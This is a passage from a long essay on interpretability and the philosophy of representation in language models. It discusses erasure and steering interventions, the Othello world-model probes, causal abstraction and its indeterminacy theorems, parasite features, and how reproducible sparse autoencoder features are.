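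This can happen even when two properties are unrelated in the texts, because it depends only on whether their probes read overlapping parts of the activation. If there are more properties than numbers in the activation, some probes must overlap. Harding says that if two properties are correlated in the training data and we can't change the information about one without changing the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent.

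The failure of one method isn't enough to establish that conclusion. Harding herself describes some alternatives. Researchers can adjust an activation gradually and penalise any change in what the other probes predict, or they can run the experiment only on inputs that have one of the two properties without the other. They can also compare the damage with the damage from erasing a random part of the activation that is the same size. Until there is reason to think that every such method would fail, the evidence shows only that the content is underdetermined.

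An erasure that has no effect is also hard to interpret. The network may have a backup mechanism that restores the information, or the method may have left some of it in a form that later layers can still use.

### Steering and correcting

*Steering* pushes an activation towards a chosen value instead of erasing information from it, as Anthropic did with the bridge direction. According to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), steering methods commonly assume that a concept is a single linear direction, is the same in every context, and is located in one layer. If any of these assumptions is false, steering may fail even though the network represents the concept. Successful steering isn't conclusive either, because a large push can move the activation far outside its normal range, and how the network behaves there may be weak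 evidence of how it ordinarily uses the state.

Harding's test for misrepresentation is a special kind of steering in which the researcher moves what the probes read towards the *true* value of P, again leaving other properties alone. If the output improves in an expected way, the original activation misrepresented P. In her example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation so that probes read "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

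The result depends on what counts as an improvement. Suppose a model still calls the bridge orange after it has been repainted blue, and we change the activation so that probes decode it as "blue". The output improves if the task is to give true answers, but gets worse if the task is to predict the next word of existing texts. Harding stipulates the task so that she doesn't have to settle whether models' states have meanings independent of human interpretation. Her test can therefore show only whether a state meets a given standard of correctness.

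*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general, and so less explanatory. If a model uses the same state to choose verbs and to translate, we would like to say simply that the state represents grammatical number. The paper also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for its own purposes. It requires beliefs to be accurate, and presumably anything that can be accurate can also be inaccurate, but accuracy needs a standard too.

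### Information, usefulness, format and use

In an April 2026 review, Baker and colleagues distinguish four things researchers may mean when they call a state a representation. A rat's brain may carry *information* about the texture of a maze's walls that isn't *useful* for finding the way through, though it would be if the rat wanted to climb out. Signals leaving the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but not in a *usable format*, because the brain has to process them a good deal before a simple decoder could identify the object. Information could also be useful and easy to read without being *actually used*, because nothing later in the system depends on it.

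Each of these supports a different claim about content.

| What researchers establish | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | P is a candidate for the content | Everything else that correlates with P |
| Usefulness | P is a better candidate than things irrelevant to the task | Which description of the task is right |
| Usable format | A later stage of a certain kind could read P | Whether any later stage does |
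| Actual use | The state affects what the system does | Which of the properties it tracks explains the effect |

A state can misrepresent something only once we consider what the state is useful for. In the review's hypothetical example, a brain area involved in recognising faces responds in the same way to an electrical socket that looks like a face. If we consider only information, the area correctly represents *face or face-like object*, which is the disjunction problem again. If its task is to find other people, its response to the socket is an error. But researchers have to choose how to describe the task, and Baker and colleagues say that nothing at this level settles a disagreement over which description is right.

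How a network actually uses its states can show which one was responsible for a particular error, but it doesn't settle what that state represents. Researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain controls its strike at prey, yet the dispute over what the frog represents continues. Damage to that part would change the frog's behaviour, but not because of anything the damaged cells represented. An intervention therefore supports a claim about content only if it produces the specific change we would expect from a state with that content.

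### A network trained on Othello moves

Othello is a good subject for these tests because researchers know exactly what is on the board after each move. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the Othello network from earlier sections, a small language model, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model learned to predict a legal next square from only the names of the squares played so far, in order. Its input did not include who had moved or which discs had changed colour. After training, its most probable move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Another copy, trained without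 any games that began on C5, one of the four possible openings, chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so the model can't simply have memorised whole games.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than their 26.7% error on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%, but never below 25.4% on the untrained network. This comparison is good evidence that the nonlinear probes weren't computing the board state themselves.

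To test for use, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one square differently. They then compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Over 1,000 boards, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Since no list of moves leads to these boards, the result is hard to explain by memorized patterns of which moves tend to follow familiar lists.

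The adjustments had to cover several layers. In one example, the layer after the first adjustment restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only when the team repeated it in later layers. A researcher who had adjusted only one layer might have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use the information.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear description of how the model stores the board, which had looked nonlinear. They did this by labelling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

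| Labels | Type of probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

They also changed the model's board by adding a single list of numbers to the activation at each layer. When they changed the owner of a disc, the average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When they removed a disc, the average was 0.02, compared with 2.73.

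The model may have more than one way to find legal moves, in which case it uses its representation of the board to different degrees at different times. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board correctly, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler method may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet changing the represented board still changed the model's moves late in the game. Measured against the legal moves for the changed board, the model made 0.11 errors on average, compared with 1.99 without the intervention.

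These experiments give strong evidence of information and use, but they test misrepresentation only indirectly. Harding's test requires correcting a board that the model has wrong, and both teams instead changed boards that it mostly had right. This model makes too few mistakes to provide many such cases, but a version that Li's team trained on games between expert players chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time. If a probe found a wrong disc in one of those cases, and correcting it led the model to choose a legal move, we would have good reason to say that the model had misrepresented the board.

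*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applies new probing methods to several language models, including some that had already been trained on ordinary text. Comparisons like this can show whether the finding is specific to one network. They are less helpful for deciding whether a state means "black" or "mine", because the two are related in the same way for every network trained on Othello.

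### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Then the disc's colour *c*, which is 1 for black and −1 for white, is:

*c* = *t* × *m*

This explains the probe results. If the model stores *t* and *m* separately, a probe has to multiply them to recover the colour. A nonlinear probe can do this, but a linear probe can only add weighted numbers. The linear probe's accuracy of 75% is about what we would expect if it recognises empty squares and guesses the colour of the rest, because roughly half the squares are empty on average over a whole game.

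The two descriptions are therefore equivalent for the activation as a whole, which carries enough information for both, but they conflict for a single direction. If there is a black disc on C4 and white is about to move, *C4 holds a black disc* is true and *C4 holds a disc of the player about to move* is false. The activation along a direction that meant "black" would keep the same sign while the disc stayed black, whereas along a direction that meant "mine" it would change sign after every move. The results of the linear probes and the interventions both support "mine". Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the model that attend only to every other move, which would help it separate one player's moves from the other's.

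They warn, however, against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Suppose a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one neuron's activity equals the square of the distance between them. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. These seem to be two descriptions of one content, since each is correct exactly when the other is. "Black" and "mine" are equivalent in this way only if we also specify whose turn it is.

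Another experiment could further test whether the directions for the discs mean "black" or "mine". Researchers could find what the model uses to keep track of the turn and reverse only that, at a layer where these directions are already in place. If a direction means "black", later layers still need information about whose turn it is to find the legal moves, so the model should start to predict the other player's legal moves. If it means "mine", later layers can find the legal moves without that information, so the predictions should stay the same.

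A more natural comparison would use two games that reach the same board with different players about to move, but such pairs are hard to find. Every move adds one disc, so games that reach the same board have had the same number of moves. The next player can differ only if someone had to pass because they had no legal move.

Games in which a player passes would also test a stranger interpretation, on which the direction means *black before odd-numbered moves and white before even-numbered ones*. Black moves first, so this interpretation agrees with "mine" until someone passes. The model has no token for a pass and has to infer it from the board. If the direction still follows the player about to move after a pass, the stranger interpretation is wrong. If it follows the move count instead, "mine" was only approximately right. Neither result would show whether the direction is about C4 or its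 mirror image, D3.

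## Whether causal experiments single out one interpretation

The experiments on the Othello network changed one square of the board at a time and checked whether the network's moves changed accordingly. *Causal abstraction* is a more demanding test, which requires interventions on a network to have the same effects as matching interventions on a simpler algorithm. If only one algorithm passed, we could interpret each internal state by its role in that algorithm.

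### The same-or-different circuit

Geiger and colleagues explain causal abstraction with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of items and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, because the items match in both pairs. It is also "yes" for a diamond and a square followed by a smiling face and a frowning face, because the items differ in both pairs. It is "no" for two diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning face.

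A simple algorithm does this in two steps.

1. Compare the two shapes, and set a variable B₁ to 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. Do the same for the two faces with a variable B₂.
2. Compare B₁ with B₂. Answer "yes" if they are equal and "no" if they aren't.

An *interchange intervention* sets an internal variable to the value it would have had on a different input. Suppose we run the algorithm on two diamonds and two smiles, so that B₁ and B₂ are both 1. Before the second step, we change B₂ to 0, its value on two diamonds, a smile and a frown. The algorithm's answer changes from "yes" to "no", although "yes" is still the correct answer for the original input.

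If a network implements this algorithm, some part of its activation should play the role of B₂. Copying that part from one run into another should change the network's answer exactly as copying the value of B₂ changes the algorithm's. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. On a yes-or-no task, guessing would score about 50%.

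### Finding a variable in an activation

Trained networks rarely keep a variable in a neuron of its own (a neuron here is one number in the activation). Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that translates an activation into a new list of the same length. Some entries in the new list stand for B₁, others for B₂, and the rest for neither. To perform an interchange intervention, a researcher translates the activations from both runs, swaps the entries for B₂, translates the result back and lets the network continue. Researchers usually train the map, adjusting it until the swaps give the answers that the algorithm predicts, and then test it on new swaps.

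In earlier work that Geiger and colleagues describe, researchers looked for B₁ and B₂ in a network that had learned the same-or-different task. They couldn't find groups of neurons that played the role of either variable. They succeeded after rotating the space of activations, a mild change because it preserves every distance and angle.

A less restrained map can find variables in surprising places. Geiger and colleagues discuss another circuit for the same task, with two internal variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the shapes match. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four items, and the output copies it. No part of this circuit compares the faces separately, but we can still recover B₂:

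B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, and 0 otherwise

Because this translation is reversible, we can imitate any intervention on the original algorithm. To imitate setting B₁ to 0, we set D₁ to 0 and replace the calculation behind D₂ with one that gives 1 exactly when the faces differ. That looks more like rebuilding the circuit than changing a value in it, but if we allow every reversible translation, this circuit implements the two-step algorithm too.

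### Any algorithm for any network that solves the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map is unrestricted and five assumptions hold, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task.

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
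3. At every layer, for each possible output, some activation would lead the network to give it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. It has a separate neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order of computation, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The match covers all interventions that use values which some input, or some earlier intervention of the same kind, would produce.

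The proof relies on there being far more real numbers than inputs, which lets the map encode the whole input in every entry of the translated list. Even an entry labelled "B₂" therefore identifies the whole input. When a researcher swaps that entry for one from another run, the new list combines records of two different inputs, which never happens in an ordinary run. The map can therefore translate the new list back into any activation that the network doesn't otherwise use. By the third assumption, some of those activations produce the answer the algorithm requires, so the map translates the list into one of them. In effect, the map already contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce them.

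The assumptions are fairly modest. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption holds almost surely for untrained language models of the standard design, if we ignore that computers store numbers to limited precision. But a real activation can't hold unlimited information, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find or use such a map.

### What the maps could do in practice

Sutter and colleagues trained small networks, with three layers of 16 neurons, on a version of the same-or-different task. With rotations and similar linear maps, the match with the two-step algorithm was much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which could suggest that the comparisons happen early in the network. With more powerful nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so the results no longer supported that conclusion. The most powerful map also reached over 80%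 accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

The team then tested Pythia, a family of openly available language models. In the task, the model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and it has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to the trained models with 31 million and 70 million weights, which can't do the task.

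These networks break the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't explain the result. The result probably occurs because every test includes a swap. After a swap, the map determines which activation the network continues from, so it can supply an ability that the network lacks.

One algorithm for the same-or-different task, which copies the first item into an internal variable and computes everything else in a single step, did not fit. All the maps scored about 50% on it, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold. Sutter and colleagues found that a nonlinear map could score over 99% on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1,280,000. They concluded that the map was too small to fit such a complicated function. No two of 1,280,000 inputs produced the same activation, so the information was still there.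 But activations were extremely close together when their inputs gave the same results for both comparisons, which would make individual items hard to tell apart.

This failure is some reason to think that the two comparisons are closer to how the network works than a copy of the first item is, since training had pushed together inputs that differ only in ways that don't matter to the comparisons. The maps guaranteed by the theorem could be learned for every algorithm except the first-item one, even on random networks, so Geiger and colleagues' remark that they could not even be learned in these experiments is true only of the first-item algorithm.

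The team also describe the perfect map in their proof as extreme overfitting, which means fitting the given examples in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones. The main Pythia experiments tested the maps on new sentences but reused the same names. When the researchers used entirely new names, they no longer found a match in the random 410-million-weight model. In the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

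### Rocks and walls

Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem when they argued that, on a simple view of computation, almost anything implements almost any program. Searle said that, on this view, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A and C. A rock in the sun is in a slightly different physical state at each moment, so we can call its first and third states "A", its second "B" and its fourth "C". On the simple view, this labelling is enough for the rock to have run the program.

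The usual reply is that a program also determines what would have happened on other inputs, while the labels for the rock cover only what did happen. Chalmers added that a program's states have parts, and that each part must correspond to a part of the physical system, with matching causal relations between the parts. A rock is very unlikely to meet these conditions.

Geiger and colleagues point out that the 2025 theorem is essentially a stronger version of the old argument, because its maps do meet demands of this kind by getting the results of interventions right, one variable at a time. The theorem also claims less than Searle did, because it applies only to networks that already solve the task. It doesn't imply that a wall is running a word processor. It leaves open *how* a network gets its answers, and therefore what its internal states represent.

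The maps in the proof resemble *orange\**, the property invented to make a swapped interpretation of "is orange" come out true. As with *orange\**, one remedy is to follow Lewis and allow only natural maps, but we would then have to say what makes a map natural.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even quite simple maps can allow several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either is true. Only the first method uses a state with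 the content *both inputs are 1*.

The team counted explanations in two ways. In the first, they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations, such as AND and OR, so that every step came out right. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. The second method started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions. The team tested only two of the 56 XOR formulas that could fit in the network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each of the two.

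Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but adding operations beyond about four didn't reduce them further. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

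These totals exaggerate the number of rival contents. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can contain two mechanisms for one job. A circuit that works alone shows what its neurons could do without the others, which may not be what they do in the whole network. And XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little random noise, so an experiment can't vary much. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they came from interventions on the network's activations and included two different algorithms, each with a perfect score.

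Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more part. They suggest stricter tests, for example that an explanation should account for all the network's states or give causal reasons for leaving some out. They also consider accepting several explanations if each lets us predict and control the network. That might be enough for engineering, but it would not settle whether a state means *both inputs are 1*.

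### Parasite features

The 2025 theorem requires unrestricted maps, so many researchers would feel safer with linear ones. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. In the paper's thought experiment, a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. One direction in the model's activations separates sentences about a man from sentences about a woman, and another controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". The model never uses the first direction to choose the verb.

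We can put numbers on this. Let *x* be −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Let *y* control the verb, so that the model writes "are" if *y* is positive and "is" if it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so *y* is −1 for both. Now take this linear alignment map:

*u* = *x*

*v* = *y* − 2*x*

For "the man", *u* is −1 and *v* is 1. For "the woman", *u* is 1 and *v* is −3. If we take *u* from the sentence about the woman and put it into the sentence about the man, *u* and *v* are both 1. Translating back gives *y* = *v* + 2*u* = 3, and the model writes "are". In the opposite swap, *y* becomes −5, and the model still writes "is". Gender had no influence on *y* until the map created one by defining *v* as *y* − 2*u*, so that changing *u* while holding *v* fixed also changes *y*. The swaps therefore make it look as if the model has a variable that makes masculine subjects take singular verbs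 and feminine subjects take plural ones.

Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a *parasite feature*. They prove that a reversible linear map can produce one whenever three conditions hold. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, another must control the output, and each group must be compact enough relative to its distance from the point where the output changes. The two directions can be unrelated. Even a rotation can produce a parasite feature under stricter conditions.

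Researchers found the gender-and-verb feature in the language model Pythia-1b using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two dimensions. That feature is implausible, but their other example is a variable proposed in a published benchmark for interpretability methods. The variable represents whether to carry a one in addition, as we do for 27 + 64 because the last digits add up to 11. If we replace its value with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, the model should answer 81 instead of 91. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible map found it.

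The team then moved activations within the two dimensions they had identified with the map and recorded the model's answers. One line separated ordinary sums that needed a carry from those that didn't, but the answers changed by 10 along a perpendicular line. When the team ran the same check on genuine subject-verb agreement, each group of sentences already lay in the region that produced its own kind of verb. Removing the two dimensions lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly depended on them. With a similar map, the team could also use the difference between carrying and not carrying to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do.

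The team acknowledge that the model may have compensated for the removal, and that it might store a carry elsewhere in some nonlinear form. Even so, the combined evidence against this particular variable is strong. The variable met Harding's conditions of information and use only because the map combined a direction that carried information with a different direction that had an effect. A high interchange-intervention accuracy had not been enough to determine the real explanation, and further experiments supplied the missing evidence.

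### Which changes of description keep a concept in one place

Parasite features come from mixing things that the network keeps apart. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) works out how much mixing leaves a causal interpretation intact. It assumes that researchers have already divided a representation into groups of numbers, called *blocks*, and matched each block to one concept. They can then transform the numbers within any block in any reversible way, and reorder the numbers as long as the labels move with them. Each concept still has its own block, and setting that block still sets the concept. Any other reversible change breaks this arrangement for at least one possible interpretation, though not necessarily for all of them.

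Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are each 0 or 1, and each is its own block. We replace them with *Y*₁, which is 1 when *X*₁ and *X*₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and *Y*₂, which equals *X*₂. This loses no information, but setting *X*₁ to 0 now means copying *Y*₂ into *Y*₁ instead of giving one variable a fixed value. We also now need both new variables to work out *X*₁.

The circuit with D₁ and D₂ differs from the two-step algorithm in the same way, because D₂ mixes the results of the two comparisons. This is a precise reason to say that the circuit has no separate part for comparing the faces. But the theorem is symmetrical, so if we begin with D₁ and D₂ as the blocks, B₂ is the mixture. Zaghw and colleagues show which new descriptions respect a given division into blocks, but not which division is the network's own. In a trained network the neurons are often the wrong blocks, which is why researchers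 had to rotate the activations.

### Does good prediction settle the content?

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem. They also accept that the network implements the algorithm, because an unrestricted map gives us, in principle, complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they think a network can easily implement an algorithm that doesn't explain it well. We see only a sample of what a system does, and usually want to know how it will behave on new inputs or after more training. An interpretation is worth having if it helps us predict this.

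Suppose a child does well at the same-or-different task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down. If the child uses the two-step algorithm, we should expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too. If the child fails, the state we called B₂ represented, at best, sameness within some narrower range. Geiger and colleagues cite similar work on language models by Huang and colleagues. By locating variables with linear maps, Huang and colleagues could predict how a model would behave on variants of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency, where other methods might fail.

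This reply does restore some facts that don't depend on anyone's purposes. For example, the map for the random Pythia model failed on new names, but the map for the trained model didn't. Results like these can also narrow down what a state means, as they would for the child.

However, new inputs can't rule out the maps in the 2025 proof, because those maps cover every possible input. But nobody could work out such a map from a sample. To build one, we would need to know the algorithm's result after each intervention in advance, so we would learn nothing new from the map. This is close to Dennett's test for a real pattern, which must have a shorter description than a full list of the data. Whether an interpretation passes that test depends much more on the network than on our purposes, although two interpretations could still do equally well.

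Further training could help decide between some interpretations that otherwise fit equally well. There is no reason to expect a map tailored to one set of weights to work after the weights change, whereas a variable that the network relies on might well survive. Two interpretations that make the same predictions for every input could therefore make different predictions about what the network will learn next. A realist can treat the result as further evidence of which interpretation is correct, and an anti-realist can accept it as a reason to prefer one.

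Explanatory aims matter more when we ask whether a state is *wrong*. Suppose a network follows the two-step algorithm, except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents them, but, as with addition and netplus, we could write the exception into the algorithm and find no mistake. Geiger and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the algorithm without the exception, even though it fits less well. One is that it is simpler, and so may predict better. The other is that the larger system may treat the network's answer for that pair as an error and tend to correct it.

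A realist could appeal to a tendency to correct errors, since it would be a fact about the system. Simplicity is harder for a realist to use. If we ignore the exception only because a simple algorithm suits what we want to explain, then whether the network has made a mistake depends partly on us, as Egan would say. Geiger and colleagues don't go quite that far, but they conclude that claims about representation are "intertwined deeply with our explanatory aims". A language model whose weights no longer change may have no tendency to correct itself on a given point, so we would often have to rely mostly on simplicity to decide whether it has made a mistake.

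Better predictions also wouldn't settle what the inputs and outputs stand for. Geiger and colleagues assume for simplicity that these already have contents, and ask only how the states between them get theirs. For example, if two inputs stand for faces, then B₂ stands for whether the faces match. But one algorithm might look up the colour of the Golden Gate Bridge, while another looks up the colour that texts give for it. Written as circuits, the two can have the same variables and connections, and respond to every intervention in the same way. An experiment that found this circuit in a language model would therefore have found both algorithms.

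## Which internal states carry the meaning, and how finely they can be labelled

We have to know which internal state we are asking about before we can ask whether the Golden Gate Bridge direction means the bridge or text about it. Anthropic's team found that direction with a sparse autoencoder. Another autoencoder might have divided the same activations differently, with one direction for the bridge in travel writing and another for the bridge in engineering reports. If nothing settles which division is the network's own, it is unclear which states have content, and therefore what that content is.

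### Finding the same vehicle twice

Egan treats content as a gloss but thinks that vehicles are real. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, argues that philosophers who combine these views haven't yet justified their realism about vehicles. Scientists usually take something to be real if they can detect it at different times and with different instruments, because one instrument's errors are unlikely to recur in the others. To apply this test to a pattern of brain activity, they need to know when two patterns count as the same.

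Suppose researchers alter a mouse so that its active neurons glow green, and on two days they see slightly different groups glow during the same behaviour. Whether this is one pattern or two depends on whether they compare the neurons' positions, their connections to one another, or where they send signals. Requiring an exact match in all of these would be too strict, because connections differ between brains and change from moment to moment. The same problem arises for a single neuron, since two recordings can match in how often it fires but differ in the timing.

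A realist might say that a pattern is real if changing it changes behaviour. Mace replies that interventions on brains are so imprecise that we don't know exactly what changed the behaviour. In practice, neuroscientists average or smooth their recordings and compare the results. Mace thinks this is reasonable science, but it can lump different vehicles together or discard details that matter to how the brain works.

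In *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace describes the problem of identifying vehicles, the internal states that carry meaning, as a radical gap in our knowledge. That makes it underdetermination in the first instance, not indeterminacy. Mace still recommends pragmatism about vehicles because the usual ways of closing such gaps fail here. One obstacle is absent in artificial networks, where researchers can change a single number and hold the others fixed, but researchers still have to decide how to group the numbers into states.

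### How a sparse autoencoder divides an activation

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction *d* and adds up the results, with a constant *b*:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity small:

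(squared distance between *x* and *x̂*) + λ × (penalty for using many or large strengths)

The number λ sets how much a short description matters compared with an accurate one. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the *k* largest strengths instead of applying a penalty. Researchers call each item in the dictionary a feature. A feature has an encoder side, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction.

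This objective doesn't measure meaning or how later layers use the activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how it can mislead. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The objective therefore rewards a large autoencoder for learning a single *blue square* feature, even if the network has no such unit.

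### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, a general feature often *splits* into narrower ones. Leask and colleagues describe a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether larger dictionaries approach a *canonical* set of features, which would be unique, complete and impossible to divide further. Some features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries improved the reconstruction when added to smaller ones, so the smaller dictionaries had been incomplete. A second autoencoder, trained on the directions in a dictionary, split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as *scientist*, *Germany* and *famous person*. The paper concludes that researchers should choose the dictionary size that suits their task. The Einstein result shows that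 we can divide the direction, but not that the network does, since a network could treat Einstein as a unit and still place him near other scientists.

*Absorption* leaves a general feature inactive on some inputs it should cover. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a "starting with S" feature that does not activate on the word "short". Suppose the network has a direction *s* for words that start with S and another, *h*, for "short", so that the activation for "short" is *s* + *h*. A dictionary that contains *s* and *h* needs two features for this word. One that contains *s* and *s* + *h* needs only one, and can still use *s* for "snake" and "sugar". The second dictionary reconstructs the activations exactly as well with a shorter description. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, average absorption rates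 reach about 0.35 and rise with dictionary size.

Absorption makes misrepresentation harder to find. If the "starting with S" feature does not activate on "short", the network may have failed to represent the first letter, or it may have represented the letter correctly and the gap is only in the dictionary.

### Changing only the random seed

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different seeds. They paired the features of two dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Only 30% of about 131,000 features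 were shared for Llama 3 8B, and 42% of about 32,000 for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Many features found in only one dictionary had good explanations, so a feature that makes sense to us may not appear in another run.

The threshold of 0.7 counts two directions as identical even if they are about 45 degrees apart. This is stricter than it sounds, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. But the threshold is still a convention about what counts as the same, and Mace worries about conventions of this kind.

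In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable features only to about 8%. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

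The individual directions of the unstable features differed between runs, but as a group the features occupied nearly the same region of the activation space every time, so they weren't just noise. Two people can likewise use different pairs of axes to describe the same points on a sheet of paper. If something like this is happening in the network, the vehicle of meaning may be the region as a whole, and there may be no fact about what an individual direction in it means.

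When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatically written explanations of the remaining features could still score well. Stability is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned than a convincing explanation is.

### Which features are stable?

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much damage removing them did. In the worst-affected models, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This result concerns only the very top of the ranking, so it need not contradict Gerasimov and colleagues. Across whole dictionaries, more important features were slightly more likely to recur.

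Delisle and Tan traced the problem to a few enormous values, which can make almost all the variation in a model's activations lie along one direction. A TopK autoencoder can rebuild that direction from many different sets of features, as long as their other contributions cancel out, and each run finds a different set. Removing one feature then does damage largely because the other contributions no longer cancel. When they removed the dominant direction before training and restored it afterwards, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Across whole dictionaries, only 44–68% recurred.

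In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features with close neighbours recurred across runs more often than isolated ones, though they had expected every run to find the isolated ones. Stability also depended heavily on how many features the autoencoder could use at once. When it could use 64, 64% of features were stable, compared with 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. At the two lower settings, matched features were active on largely the same tokens, but Lim and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that the features have the same causal role.

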